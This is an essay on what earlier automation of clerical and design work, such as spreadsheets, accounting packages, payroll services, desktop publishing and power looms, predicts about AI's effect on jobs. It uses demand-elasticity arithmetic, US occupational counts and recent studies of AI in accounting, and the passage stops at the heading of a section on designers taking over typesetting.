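# What earlier automation of clerical and design work predicts about AI and jobs

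## How automating part of a job can raise or lower the number of jobs

When a machine takes over part of an occupation's work, employment in that occupation can fall or rise, and employment in related occupations can move the opposite way. What determined the direction when office and design software spread from the late 1970s onwards, and does the same thing determine it for artificial intelligence (AI)?

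Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Spreadsheets changed the work of bookkeeping clerks and accountants, and word processing changed the work of typists and secretaries. Desktop publishing did the same for typesetters and graphic designers, as did computer-aided design for drafters and engineers. Cash machines changed the work of bank tellers, and automatic switching changed the work of telephone operators. Compilers (programs that translate readable code into machine instructions) and packaged software changed programmers' work long before coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. A few ideas from economics help explain all of these cases.

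### Tasks and occupations

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as adding a column of figures or drawing a plan. An occupation is a category of job that statistical agencies count, and it includes many tasks. Machines take over tasks, and a forecast that assumes they will therefore take over whole occupations can go badly wrong. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine-learning specialists, judged that the technology of the day could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the Boston University economist James Bessen pointed out that none of the 37 had been completely automated.

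In complete automation, machines take over all of an occupation's tasks and its jobs disappear. In partial automation, people keep some of the tasks, and the number of jobs can rise or fall depending on demand. If a machine does 90 per cent of the work on each unit, the occupation keeps the same number of jobs when customers buy ten times as many units. Partial automation has been much more common. Bessen checked which of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census still existed in 2010. Boardinghouse keepers had disappeared because people no longer wanted boardinghouses, and telegraph operators because the telegraph was obsolete. Automation largely explains only one disappearance, that of elevator operators. The comparison stops in 2010, and Bessen acknowledged that later AI might automate whole occupations.

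Studies of AI also need to distinguish tasks from occupations. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured how far AI could do individual tasks between 2010 and 2023, and found that employers' demand for labour later fell in the more exposed tasks. Their model treats the reallocation of work that follows as a separate effect, so lower demand for labour in a task does not necessarily mean lower demand in the occupation. According to the theory in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the share of a job's steps that AI can do is a poor guide to what happens to the job when those steps depend on one another, because their order also affects the gain from automating them.

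### What happens to jobs when the price falls

Partial automation reduces the labour needed to make each unit of a product. If firms compete, it also lowers the price, and customers buy more. Demand elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent.

Suppose a firm sells reports, each of which needs an hour of calculation by a clerk and an hour of interpretation by an adviser. Neither can do the other's work. The firm employs 100 clerks and 100 advisers at the same wage, so each occupation accounts for half the cost. A tool then doubles the amount of work a clerk can do in an hour. With wages unchanged, the clerk's share falls to a quarter of the original cost, the adviser's stays at half, and the price of a report drops from 1 to 0.75.

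At an elasticity of 1, output rises by a third (1 ÷ 0.75). The firm needs half as many clerks per report, so it now needs 67 of them where it had 100, while the advisers, whose work per report has not changed, go from 100 to 133. The total stays at 200, because at this elasticity customers spend exactly as much as before. Other elasticities give very different numbers of clerks:

| Demand elasticity | Reports sold (100 before) | Clerks (100 before) | Advisers (100 before) |
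|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 133 | 67 | 133 |
| 1.5 | 154 | 77 | 154 |
| 2.41 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 237 | 119 | 237 |

The number of clerk jobs rises by about 19 per cent at an elasticity of 3 and stays the same at 2.41, the clerks' break-even elasticity. Below that, clerks lose jobs even though customers may be spending more on reports than before.

The advisers are a complementary occupation, meaning that more of their work is needed when another task gets cheaper. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2016) describes a large-scale case in early industrial Britain. After machines made cotton yarn cheap in the 1780s, manufacturers needed far more weavers, and the earnings of hand-loom weavers rose sharply. He also argues that those high earnings made it worthwhile to develop a power loom. By this argument, higher earnings in a complementary occupation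 increase the incentive to automate it.

### Why the break-even elasticity is usually above one

The figure of 2.41 depends on the clerks' share of the cost. Write *s* for that share and *g* for the factor by which the tool multiplies their output. The new price is 1 − *s* + *s*/*g*, and the clerks keep their numbers when the rise in output exactly matches *g*. That gives a break-even elasticity of

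$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\ln g}{-\ln(1 - s + s/g)}$$

If the clerks account for the whole cost, *s* is 1, the two logarithms cancel and the break-even elasticity is 1. The familiar rule that jobs grow if demand elasticity exceeds one is exactly right only in this case. For a tool that doubles output, the break-even rises to about 1.5 when the occupation accounts for three quarters of the cost, 5.2 when it accounts for a quarter, and 13.5 when it accounts for a tenth. Making clerical work cheaper barely lowers the price of something that consists mostly of other people's work, so demand grows little.

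A better tool raises the break-even elasticity further. Had the tool multiplied each clerk's output by ten, the price would have fallen only to 0.55, since the advisers still cost 0.50 per report, and the break-even elasticity would have been 3.85. At an elasticity of 3, the number of clerks rises from 100 to 119 when each clerk's output doubles, but a fivefold increase leaves only 93. The clerks' share of the cost shrinks as the tool improves, and is already down to a third after the doubling, so each further improvement lowers the price by less. An occupation can therefore grow and then shrink as the same technology improves, even if customers respond to price in the same way throughout.

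The example also assumes that clerks and advisers cannot swap work. Real firms can often move some of it. Substitution between occupations occurs when work moves from one occupation to another that can now do it with the new tool, as page composition moved from typesetters to designers. Economists measure how readily this happens by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in the fixed-proportions example. For small changes, the standard result for the demand for any one input, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) presents in its labour economics lectures as the "fundamental law of factor demand", combines the two. An occupation with cost share *s* gains jobs from its own automation when

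$$(1-s)\,\sigma + s\,\varepsilon > 1$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and ε the demand elasticity. With σ at zero the break-even elasticity is simply 1/*s*, which for the clerks is 2. (The doubling is a large change, hence 2.41.) With σ at 0.5 it comes down to 1.5, and with σ at 1 it is 1 whatever the share. If σ is high enough, the automated occupation can grow even when customers buy nothing extra, because it takes work from its neighbours.

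Neighbouring occupations gain jobs only if ε, how strongly customers respond to the price, is larger than σ, how easily the work can move between occupations. The same comparison determines how an input's small share of costs affects demand for it. As Peirson (1988) explains in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, John Hicks showed that a small share makes demand for an input less responsive when the product's demand elasticity exceeds the elasticity of substitution, and more responsive when it is lower. This corrected the economist Alfred Marshall, who had held that a small share always makes demand less responsive.

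*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire either people or AI workers, and its results point the same way. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at a demand elasticity of 1.5, well above one, but by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 at 8. AI does about a third of the work in every case. At the lowest elasticity, reduced hiring eliminates more jobs than layoffs do (13.0 against 8.6 per run). These results come from a model, and the exact thresholds depend on its setup.

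This arithmetic holds pay fixed. According to *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), the effect on pay depends on whether the technology takes over the tasks that need less expertise or makes expert skill available to more people. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson have developed this distinction.

### Weavers and full closets

Weaving is the classic example of an occupation that grew as it was automated. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) recounts that the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth fell by 98 per cent over the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers rose. Cloth became cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that the mills needed more weavers. Inventions automated weavers' tasks one at a time, such as replacing empty bobbins or fixing broken threads, and each weaver came to tend several looms. Their remaining skills became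 more valuable, and late in the century their wages rose sharply relative to those of other workers.

Bessen attributes the 98 per cent to automation, but by his own earlier estimate that is a little too simple. *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012) estimated that much of the growth in output per hour came from better workers, who spent less time watching the looms, rather than from the inventions themselves.

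This employment growth did not last. The US industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Productivity grew at a fairly steady rate throughout, so faster automation did not cause the reversal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), Bessen attributes the reversal to demand. His model treats labour as the only cost, so the price of cloth equals the wage divided by output per worker, and the break-even elasticity is exactly 1. Ignoring other costs is a reasonable approximation for cloth, where output per worker closely tracked the ratio of wages to prices for well over a century, but it would be a poor one for an occupation that supplies a small part of many products.

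In the rest of the model, each use of cloth has a value to the buyer. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal, and curtains much less. People buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. Suppose the possible uses add up to 100 yards, with values spread evenly from zero to $10 a yard. At a price of $8 people buy 20 yards and spend $160. At $5 they buy 50 yards and spend $250. At $2 they buy 80 yards and spend $160. Since labour is the whole cost and the wage is fixed, the number of weavers rises and then falls with spending as the price drops. The demand elasticity at those three prices is 4, 1 and 0.25. Bessen proves that several common distributions of value, including the bell curve, also make demand elastic when the price is high enough and inelastic when it is low enough.

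In a short account of the research for general readers, Bessen, in *Automation and jobs*, gives the plain version. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing, and cheaper cloth met a large unmet want. By the middle of the twentieth most people had full closets, and further price cuts sold little more. Demand had become saturated. His estimates for three US industries, which he calls very rough, show how far the elasticity fell:

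| Industry | Early demand elasticity | Late demand elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The obvious rival explanation is that people spend a smaller share of their money on necessities as they get richer. Bessen replies that rising income cannot explain why demand for cloth soared initially, and that prices changed far more than incomes did. Between 1810 and 2011, US income per head rose thirtyfold, while the inflation-adjusted price of cotton cloth fell by a factor of about a thousand. The fitted curves match consumption per head closely, but they cover only three manufactured goods. The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both the curves and the data are smooth and many other things changed steadily over those two centuries. The exercise does establish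 that the same technology, improving at much the same pace, can add jobs for decades and then remove them.

Bessen concluded that AI would increase jobs where it served large unmet needs and reduce them where demand was already satisfied. He limited the claim to ten or twenty years, because a rapid fall in costs could satisfy demand in markets where lower prices now raise sales substantially. The claim also applies only while people still do part of the work, because once a machine does all of it, demand no longer affects employment in that occupation.

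An occupation can grow while many of its incumbent workers, the people already in it when a new technology arrives, end up worse off. This happened to weavers after the power loom arrived. Britain had close to a quarter of a million hand-loom weavers at the peak, around 1810 to 1820, according to Allen. The power loom moved the work into factories, where women ran the machines for less than the hand weavers had earned. Hand-loom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25 per cent less than them by 1820, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a summary of research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Hand-loom weavers' real wages eventually fell to about a quarter of their peak. Hundreds of thousands still stayed in the trade, partly because they disliked the factories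 and partly because the factories were not yet growing fast enough to employ them.

### The Jevons paradox

Discussions of AI and jobs often invoke the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises its total use because demand elasticity is above one. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would not save Britain's coal, because greater efficiency made coal-powered industry cheaper, and industry then expanded and burned more coal than before. He called the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas" in a passage that *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) reprints and discusses.

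Nineteenth-century weaving is an example of the Jevons paradox, with labour in place of coal. It is a special case of the arithmetic above, so cost shares matter here too. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy enough extra reports to raise spending by 15 per cent, yet the clerks lose 23 of their 100 jobs. An elasticity above one is enough to increase the use of a resource only when that resource makes up the whole cost of what people buy, or when work can move to it from elsewhere. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) includes a further condition for labour, that the technology must not be able to replace people easily in the remaining tasks.

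### How to read occupational counts

Counts of workers by occupation are the main evidence for what office software did to jobs, but they mislead in several ways. The simplest is that total employment also grows. If an occupation adds 10 per cent to its numbers while total employment grows by 30 per cent, its share of all jobs falls by about 15 per cent, and an account that reports only the increase leaves out the more important change. Absolute numbers still matter to the people in the occupation, so both figures are necessary. Bessen's finding that US occupations with more computer use grew slightly faster on balance is about this kind of relative growth.

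Job totals also depend on who is counted and how. Counting workers alone hides a shift towards part-time work, so Bessen converts hours into full-time equivalents, at 2,080 hours a year, when he counts bank tellers. His main sample covers wage and salary workers but not the self-employed, which could make a real difference in a trade with many freelancers.

The US Census Bureau also revises its occupational definitions, adds new occupations, drops old ones and folds those that have become too small into larger groups. An occupation can therefore seem to collapse or boom in a single year because its definition changed. To follow occupations from 1980 to 2013, Bessen combined some categories and dropped 24 that did not appear in every year, which left 317. The dropped categories held under 3 per cent of the workers, and a rerun on 450 more detailed categories for 2000 to 2013 gave broadly similar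 results, which suggests the averages are reliable. For a single occupation, a sudden change that coincides with a new classification is doubtful until a consistent series confirms it.

Jobs that disappear after a new technology arrives may have been lost to imports, outsourcing, a recession or a change in taste. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) calculated that rising productivity, without enough new demand to match it, accounts for 71 per cent of the production jobs that US cotton and synthetic weaving lost between 1950 and 2011, but only 35 per cent of those lost after 1995. By then the mills' customers, the American clothing makers, were collapsing under foreign competition, while imports of cloth itself were still modest. Someone who looked only at weaving technology and jobs would have missed this and blamed automation for the later losses too.

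In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found that occupations heavy in routine work, meaning repetitive tasks that follow explicit rules, had begun to decline well before computers were in wide use. Economists have often blamed computers for the shrinking share of routine work, and this study did much to establish that link. A chart that starts in the year the software went on sale would leave out the earlier decline.

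## Spreadsheets, bookkeeping clerks and accountants

The number of bookkeeping clerks, who record a business's transactions and keep its accounts up to date, fell, while the number of accountants, who prepare and check financial statements and advise on them, grew. People who argue that office automation creates jobs often cite the spreadsheet, which they say created more jobs for accountants than it eliminated for clerks. But the spreadsheet was probably not the main thing that replaced the clerks, and the number of accountants probably grew more slowly than the rest of the workforce in the years that the most detailed figures cover.

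### Calculation on paper

Before 1979 a spreadsheet was ruled paper, often spread across two facing pages of a ledger. Rows held items of income or expense, columns held months or years, and the totals from several sheets went into a larger master sheet. Changing one figure could mean hours of work with a pencil, a rubber and a calculator, as Tim Harford explains in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*.

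For *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, Goldstein (2015) interviewed Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s. To make a change on a paper spreadsheet, Sneider had to erase the old figures, add up every column again and then add across the sheet, so a small revision could take a day.

Don Jackson, a Cincinnati accountant with 40 to 50 clients, mostly small businesses, described his work to the journalist Steven Levy (1984). Before electronic spreadsheets, if a client asked, for example, what would happen to a billing procedure if the interest rate went from 15 to 18 per cent, Jackson had to redo the whole sheet on a hand calculator, and an employee checked the results. He said the work took 20 hours by hand and 15 minutes with an electronic spreadsheet.

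Computers could already do these sums. Mattessich's *Early History of Spreadsheets* dates the first computerised spreadsheet to 1961–64, and by the 1970s large companies ran financial models on mainframes. But the mainframes belonged to data-processing departments, so managers had to ask for forecasts. The new software let them do the calculations themselves, at their own desks.

### VisiCalc, Lotus 1-2-3 and Excel

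Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, and his friend Bob Frankston, a programmer, put VisiCalc on sale on 17 October 1979. It ran on the Apple II personal computer and displayed a grid into which the user typed numbers and formulas. When the user changed a number, the program recalculated everything that depended on it, so the user no longer had to do the arithmetic or copy totals from sheet to sheet by hand. The user still had to decide which figures to include, how they were related and what the result meant.

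Accountants took up spreadsheet software in large numbers only when Lotus 1-2-3 arrived for the IBM PC in 1983. It sold more than 100,000 copies in its first nine months, according to Public Accountant, and the Journal of Accountancy credits it, rather than VisiCalc, with letting accountants throw away their ruled pads. A copy cost about $500, and a computer to run it cost about $3,000. Levy expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs in 1984, nearly as many as there were accountants in the country, so many of the buyers must have been in other occupations.

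Microsoft launched Excel on 30 September 1985, for the Macintosh only, and it took years to dominate the market (Financial Accountant, *Recalc or die*, 2025). It now has close to 750 million users (Bacudo, *Microsoft taps finance body to guide Copilot in Excel*, 2026). By the late 1980s, accountants had already been using spreadsheets for several years, which matters for the job counts because one of the two popular sets starts in 1987.

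### Where the job counts come from

The more famous set of figures comes from Planet Money, an economics podcast from the US broadcaster NPR. According to the BBC article, the podcast counted 400,000 fewer accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. The episode first ran in 2015, according to WUSF's *Episode 606* (2017). The BBC article credits the podcast but gives no statistical source, and Goldstein's shorter radio report on the same subject gives the direction of change for each occupation without numbers.

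Turner (2023), in *Worried AI will take your job?*, quotes the other set of figures, which comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Between 1987 and 2000, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from about 2 million to just above 1.5 million. Over the same period, the number of accountants and auditors rose from about 1.3 million to about 1.5 million, and the number of management analysts and financial managers rose from about 0.6 million to about 1.5 million.

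These numbers almost certainly come from the Current Population Survey, a household survey that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2000) calls it the chief source of data on the labour force. The numbers cannot come from the BLS's survey of employers, because its *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* put accountants and auditors at only 863,320.

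The two surveys differ by more than 600,000 accountants in the same year, three times the growth that Morgan Stanley reports over thirteen years, which is a reason to be cautious about these counts. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, but they are too few to explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from how each survey assigns people to occupations, since many who call themselves accountants may hold jobs that their employers would classify differently.

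Planet Money's figures have another problem because they span January 2003, when the household survey adopted new occupational codes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical CPS employment for 1983‐99* calls this "a complete break in comparability". Morgan Stanley's period ends before that change but includes a 1994 redesign of the survey, and the Bureau warns against directly comparing data from after the redesign with earlier years. Both sets of figures can show only the direction and rough size of a change.

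### Did accountants outgrow the workforce?

Total US employment rose 22 per cent, from 112.4 million in 1987 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employed persons by major occupation, annual averages, 1987-2000*) to 136.9 million in 2001 (BLS, *Employed persons by occupation, sex, and age*). Morgan Stanley's figures stop a year earlier, which makes little difference to the comparison.

| Occupation | 1987 (millions) | 2000 (millions) | Change in jobs | Change in share of all jobs |
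|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 2.0 | 1.5 | −25% | −38% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1.3 | 1.5 | +15% | −5% |
| Management analysts and financial managers | 0.6 | 1.5 | +150% | +105% |
| All of these together | 3.9 | 4.5 | +15% | −5% |

The number of accountants grew by about 15 per cent between 1987 and 2000, more slowly than total employment, so their share of all jobs fell slightly. The figures are rounded, though, so the true numbers could have been 1.25 million in 1987 and 1.55 million in 2000. In that case the number of accountants grew by 24 per cent, slightly faster than total employment, which would still not be a boom.

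Turner concludes that new, adjacent jobs "more than offset" the loss of clerks. This is correct in absolute numbers, as the whole group gained about 600,000 jobs, but it would have needed to gain about 850,000 to keep its share of employment. The gain also came entirely from managers and analysts, because the combined number of clerks and accountants fell from 3.3 to 3.0 million.

Accountants did better over the longer period since 1980. Total employment grew by about half between 1980 and 2015, so a gain of 600,000 accountants was faster growth if there were fewer than 1.2 million in 1980. That is likely, since there were 1.3 million in 1987. But only about 200,000 of the 600,000 were added between 1987 and 2000. Some of the rest probably came after 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in response to the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. The act required companies to document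 and test their financial controls, which would have created work for accountants even without the spreadsheet.

The timing of the clerks' decline also fits poorly with the usual story about spreadsheets. Planet Money reports a net loss of 400,000 clerk jobs since 1980, and Morgan Stanley reports a loss of a little under 500,000 since 1987. Together, these figures place practically the whole loss after 1987. If VisiCalc and Lotus 1-2-3 had been the main cause, the number of clerks should have started falling in the early 1980s.

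### Managers, analysts and job titles

Management analysts, who are mostly consultants, and financial managers added about 900,000 jobs between 1987 and 2000. Both groups spend much of their time with financial models, so the spreadsheet may explain some of the increase, but part of it was common to managers of every kind. The BLS category of executive, administrative and managerial jobs grew 54 per cent, from 13.3 million in 1987 to 20.5 million in 2001. If analysts and financial managers had grown only at that rate, they would have numbered about 920,000. General managerial growth therefore accounts for a little over a third of the increase and leaves nearly 600,000 jobs to explain.

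Formal reclassification explains little of the remainder, because the occupational codes changed only slightly between 1987 and 2000. Changes in job titles may explain more. The household survey relies on people's descriptions of their own work, so a company that renames its chief accountant "financial manager" moves a job from one row of the table to another. The counts don't show how often this happened. Where the boundaries between occupations are drawn can change the totals substantially. Under the old codes, the United States had 20.6 million executives, administrators and managers in 2002. Later editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics table, which use the codes introduced in 2003, give 14.5 million people in management occupations for the same year, because the BLS had moved several kinds of business specialist, including accountants, into separate groups.

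Financial deregulation also raised demand for financial managers. Between 1980 and 1999 Congress phased out ceilings on the interest that banks paid on deposits, let banks operate across state lines, and allowed them to merge with securities firms and insurers. Banks needed people to price new products and assess mergers, and would have hired some of them even without spreadsheets. But management consultants work in every industry, so financial deregulation is a weak explanation for their growth. Spreadsheets were probably one of several causes of the rise. Estimating each cause's share of the 600,000 would require data on which firms adopted the software and when.

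### Accounting packages and payroll services

A spreadsheet automates recalculation, but bookkeeping clerks spent most of their day recording transactions and copying them from one book to another. If a shop using a manual system buys $500 of stock on credit, the clerk enters the purchase in a journal, copies it to the supplier's account, and adds it to the stock and payables accounts in the general ledger. At the end of the month, the clerk totals all the accounts to check that debits equal credits, and looks for the mistake if they don't. A spreadsheet helps with the totals, but somebody still has to type in each entry and copy it to the right places.

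With an accounting package, the clerk enters the purchase once, and the program updates every account it affects, keeps the books in balance and prints the month-end statements. Such programs existed before VisiCalc, as the BBC article notes. Large companies ran them on mainframes, and cheap versions for personal computers spread to small businesses during the 1980s and 1990s, when the number of clerks fell.

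Payroll services removed a whole task from the office. The employer sends in the hours worked, and the service calculates wages and tax, pays the staff and files the tax forms. Automatic Data Processing, an American firm, was selling payroll processing by the 1950s. For the client's clerk, payroll was almost completely automated, although some of the work continued at the service company, where each employee handled many clients.

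Accounting packages and payroll services are more likely than the spreadsheet to have reduced clerks' jobs, because the work they took over more closely matched what clerks did. The evidence is circumstantial, since the national job counts can't separate the effects of different kinds of software. Lower costs also brought in little extra work for clerks, because a business needs only one set of books and one payroll however cheap they become.

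### What cheap recalculation made people want

Accountants were in a different position because customers wanted more of what they sold. Levy's essay is the best contemporary description of how this happened, and almost everyone he interviewed talked about the "what if" question. Archie Barrett, who worked for the House Armed Services Committee, said that before spreadsheets there was barely time to do the totals. With them, he could see at once how ordering more or fewer tanks would change the defence budget.

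Sneider, by then a partner at a national accounting firm, built a spreadsheet model for a client who was thinking of paying $12 million for a factory that made artificial turf. The two of them could add a production line, change the mortgage rate or raise wages, and see the results immediately. On paper, each change would have taken about a day to work through, and few clients would have paid for more than one or two.

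Routine reporting grew as well. Executives who had made do with quarterly figures began asking for monthly, weekly and even daily ones, and moving from quarterly to weekly reports means producing thirteen times as many. Frankston noticed that expectations were rising along with output. People who would once have guessed, he told Levy, "now feel obligated to run the numbers". This higher standard for supporting a decision adds to demand beyond the effect of a lower price.

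Jackson's figures help to show why accountants could gain from a tool that did so much of their work. Suppose a piece of advice took 20 hours of calculation and five hours of thought. If Jackson did both, his labour was the whole cost, so his break-even elasticity was 1. If a clerk did the calculation for the same hourly pay, the clerk's break-even elasticity was about 2.8. When demand elasticity falls between those two figures, the same tool can add work for someone who does both the calculation and the thinking, and remove it from someone who only calculates.

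People other than accountants did some of the new analysis. Levy describes the chief financial officer of Connecticut Mutual, an insurance company, whose experts had trouble producing some information he wanted. He took an Apple computer and VisiCalc home for the weekend and produced it himself, and the following week the experts came to learn VisiCalc. Junior analysts elsewhere were writing 50-page reports with charts, without help from secretaries or the data-processing department. In these cases one occupation took over work from another, which fits the table above, where the number of analysts and managers grew ten times as fast as the number of accountants.

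Levy mostly interviewed enthusiasts, including staff at Lotus, and he counted no jobs. His essay is good evidence that people asked for far more calculation once it became easy, but it cannot show how many accountants that extra demand employed. He also reported that a Texas oil and gas company had just fired several executives after errors in a spreadsheet model contributed to a loss of millions of dollars on an acquisition. People still had to judge whether a model was sound, because the software did not.

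### Accountants' pay

Much less is known about how the spreadsheet affected accountants' pay than about how it affected their employment. Caspar David Peter, an accounting professor at Rotterdam School of Management, has begun to study its effect on pay. The school's *From ledgers to Lotus* (2026) announces a fellowship with funding for the project, but there are no results to cite yet.

The fellowship comes from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, and *Introducing our newest AIEI Cohort!* lists the project as a study of spreadsheet technology and auditor wages. Each project receives $75,000, and the *AI Economy Institute Cohort 3 Open Call* schedules manuscripts for November 2026 and a book for January 2027. Microsoft sells the leading spreadsheet and a great deal of AI, though it says the research is independent. The study could show whether experienced accountants gained more than beginners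 when spreadsheets sped up calculation, which would be a useful precedent for AI.

Research on later software is less encouraging. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter link newer accounting technology to weaker demand for accountants, in both jobs and wages. Students seem to have turned away from accounting in response. Accounting majors fell from 22 per cent of American undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14 per cent in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10 to 16 per cent.

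This may help to explain why employers complain of a shortage of accountants while the occupation shrinks. The number of employed accountants and auditors in 2021 was 17 per cent below its 2019 peak, according to a Bloomberg Tax analysis reported by Fortune (2022). UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* suggests that labour-saving software may have contributed. It could do so by holding down pay, which would discourage students from entering the profession. The fall came before ChatGPT, so generative AI did not cause most of the difference between the number of accountants in 2019 and today.

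### Generative AI in accounting

Two studies of AI in accounting work seem at first to disagree. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes the first, in which Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed detailed task records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that use AI accounting tools. Accountants who used AI supported more clients each week and finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner than those who did not. They spent 8.5 per cent less time on routine processing and more on talking to clients and checking quality. They also kept more detailed records, reporting 12 per cent more categories, for example by separating bonuses and benefits from payroll.

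Experienced accountants gained more than junior staff. They stepped in when the AI system marked an answer as low-confidence, whereas junior staff more often accepted such answers unchanged. Among those surveyed, 62 per cent worried about AI errors and 37 per cent about job stability. The study's main limitation is that accountants and firms chose whether to adopt the tools, and early adopters may already have been faster. It also measured work rather than employment, so it cannot show whether the firms hired more or fewer people.

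The other study did look at hiring. Daniela De la Parra, John Gallemore, Stephen Glaeser and Jens Böke followed about 6,800 public companies through more than 76 million job postings from 2014 to 2023, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* (May 2026). They measured investment in AI by counting advertisements for "AI specialists", people who combine AI skills with accounting work. For each AI specialist a company sought, it posted on average about five fewer jobs requiring accounting skills, including about two fewer traditional posts such as auditor or tax specialist.

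The companies that invested also filed their annual reports about five days sooner and paid roughly $425,000 less for their audits. Profitability and the rate of serious accounting errors did not change noticeably. Gallemore expects that there will be fewer accountants and that those who remain will become more productive.

The ratio of five postings to one is large, but it applies to a small base, since AI roles made up under 3 per cent of postings in each area of accounting. Postings are also an imperfect measure of jobs, because a company can advertise less when fewer people leave or when it sends work to an outside firm. The technology was mostly machine learning of the kind that preceded ChatGPT.

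Differences in demand reconcile the two findings. Choi and Xie studied firms that sell accounting to others. Such a firm can use the time it saves to take on more clients, at least until its competitors have the same tools. Some of those clients will come from rival firms, so growth at one firm need not mean more accounting work in total. The UNC researchers studied public companies, each of which must file one annual report however cheap it becomes to prepare. In these companies' accounting departments, as among bookkeeping clerks in the 1990s, faster work mostly means fewer people.

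AI systems have also improved a great deal since both studies collected their data. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, tested 12 licensed junior accountants on simplified tasks from an accounting benchmark built by Mercor, a company that supplies expert work to AI developers. The accountants averaged about 37 per cent and mostly took between 30 minutes and three hours per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. In spring 2025 the best models had only just passed the accountants' average.

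VisiCalc did the arithmetic in a model that an accountant had designed, whereas the AI in Mercor's test completed the whole assignment. But somebody had already decided what to ask and gathered the material, and there were no clients to question. Barton also points out that benchmark scores have soared with little, if any, increase so far in US productivity growth. Still, well-defined assignments of this length are a large part of what junior accountants do, and doing them is how they learn to judge whether an answer is right.

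## Desktop publishing, typesetters and graphic designers

Accounting packages let fewer clerks keep the same books, but typesetters lost their work to another occupation. They had turned designers' plans into finished columns of type, and from the mid-1980s graphic designers began to do this themselves with software on desktop computers. Within about twenty years typesetting had lost most of its jobs, while the number of designers had grown. The software also created a new occupation, the desktop publisher. Official forecasters expected it to boom, but it has since lost more than four fifths of its jobs.

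### A printed page before 1985

A brochure or magazine advertisement used to pass through several firms. The designer sketched the page by hand and wrote down the typeface, size and column width for each piece of text. A typesetting company typed the text into its machines and produced long strips of finished type. Compositors cut up the strips and pasted them onto a board, leaving spaces for the pictures. The designer marked corrections and sent the page back, and the typesetters reset the faulty lines.

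When everybody had approved the board, a camera operator photographed it onto film, and the printer made plates from the film. Printers call all this work "prepress". The client saw the last proof, the blueline, only after the job had gone to film, so a late change meant repeating several stages. Too often, according to CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* (2006), an article for the printing trade, jobs took twice as long and cost twice as much as expected. Typesetters charged for each change a client requested. Some older typographers admitted in private that these "author's alterations" made up half their billings and were the most profitable part of the business.

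### Phototypesetting and the printers' union

Typesetters had already gone through a century of mechanisation, which *Out of Sorts* (Brown, 2022) traces from hand-setting in the 1880s to digital type in the 1980s. The Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast whole lines of type in hot metal, disrupted the hand-setting trade at the end of the nineteenth century. But the International Typographical Union won control of the new machines for its members and became one of the strongest unions in the United States.

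Phototypesetting, which formed letters on photographic film or paper, began to replace hot metal in the 1960s. Newspapers could also run their typesetting machines from punched tape, so a typist could do much of an operator's job. The New York branch of the printers' union accepted tape in a 1964 contract. In 1974 it let the New York Times and the Daily News automate their composing rooms freely, and in return the printers already working there got jobs for life. The newspapers did not have to replace those printers when they retired.

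Jacobin's introduction to Neuschatz's interview *As the Ink Fades* (2017) attributes the union's decline to its failure to adapt to new technology. This seems a little harsh. The union had adapted well to the Linotype, which weighed over a tonne and stood in a composing room that union members controlled. It had no such control over a computer on a designer's desk. Desktop publishing also did not destroy the union, which dissolved in 1986, only a year after the first popular page-layout program went on sale.

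Independent typesetting companies lasted longer, because they could buy the new phototypesetters themselves and their customers still had no other way to get type. WhatTheyThink, a printing trade site, dates their peak to around 1990, when the United States had more than 4,000 of them. By then, word processing had begun to take away their income from typing, since customers could hand over text on a disk, and desktop publishing took away the rest of their income.

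### Designers take over composition

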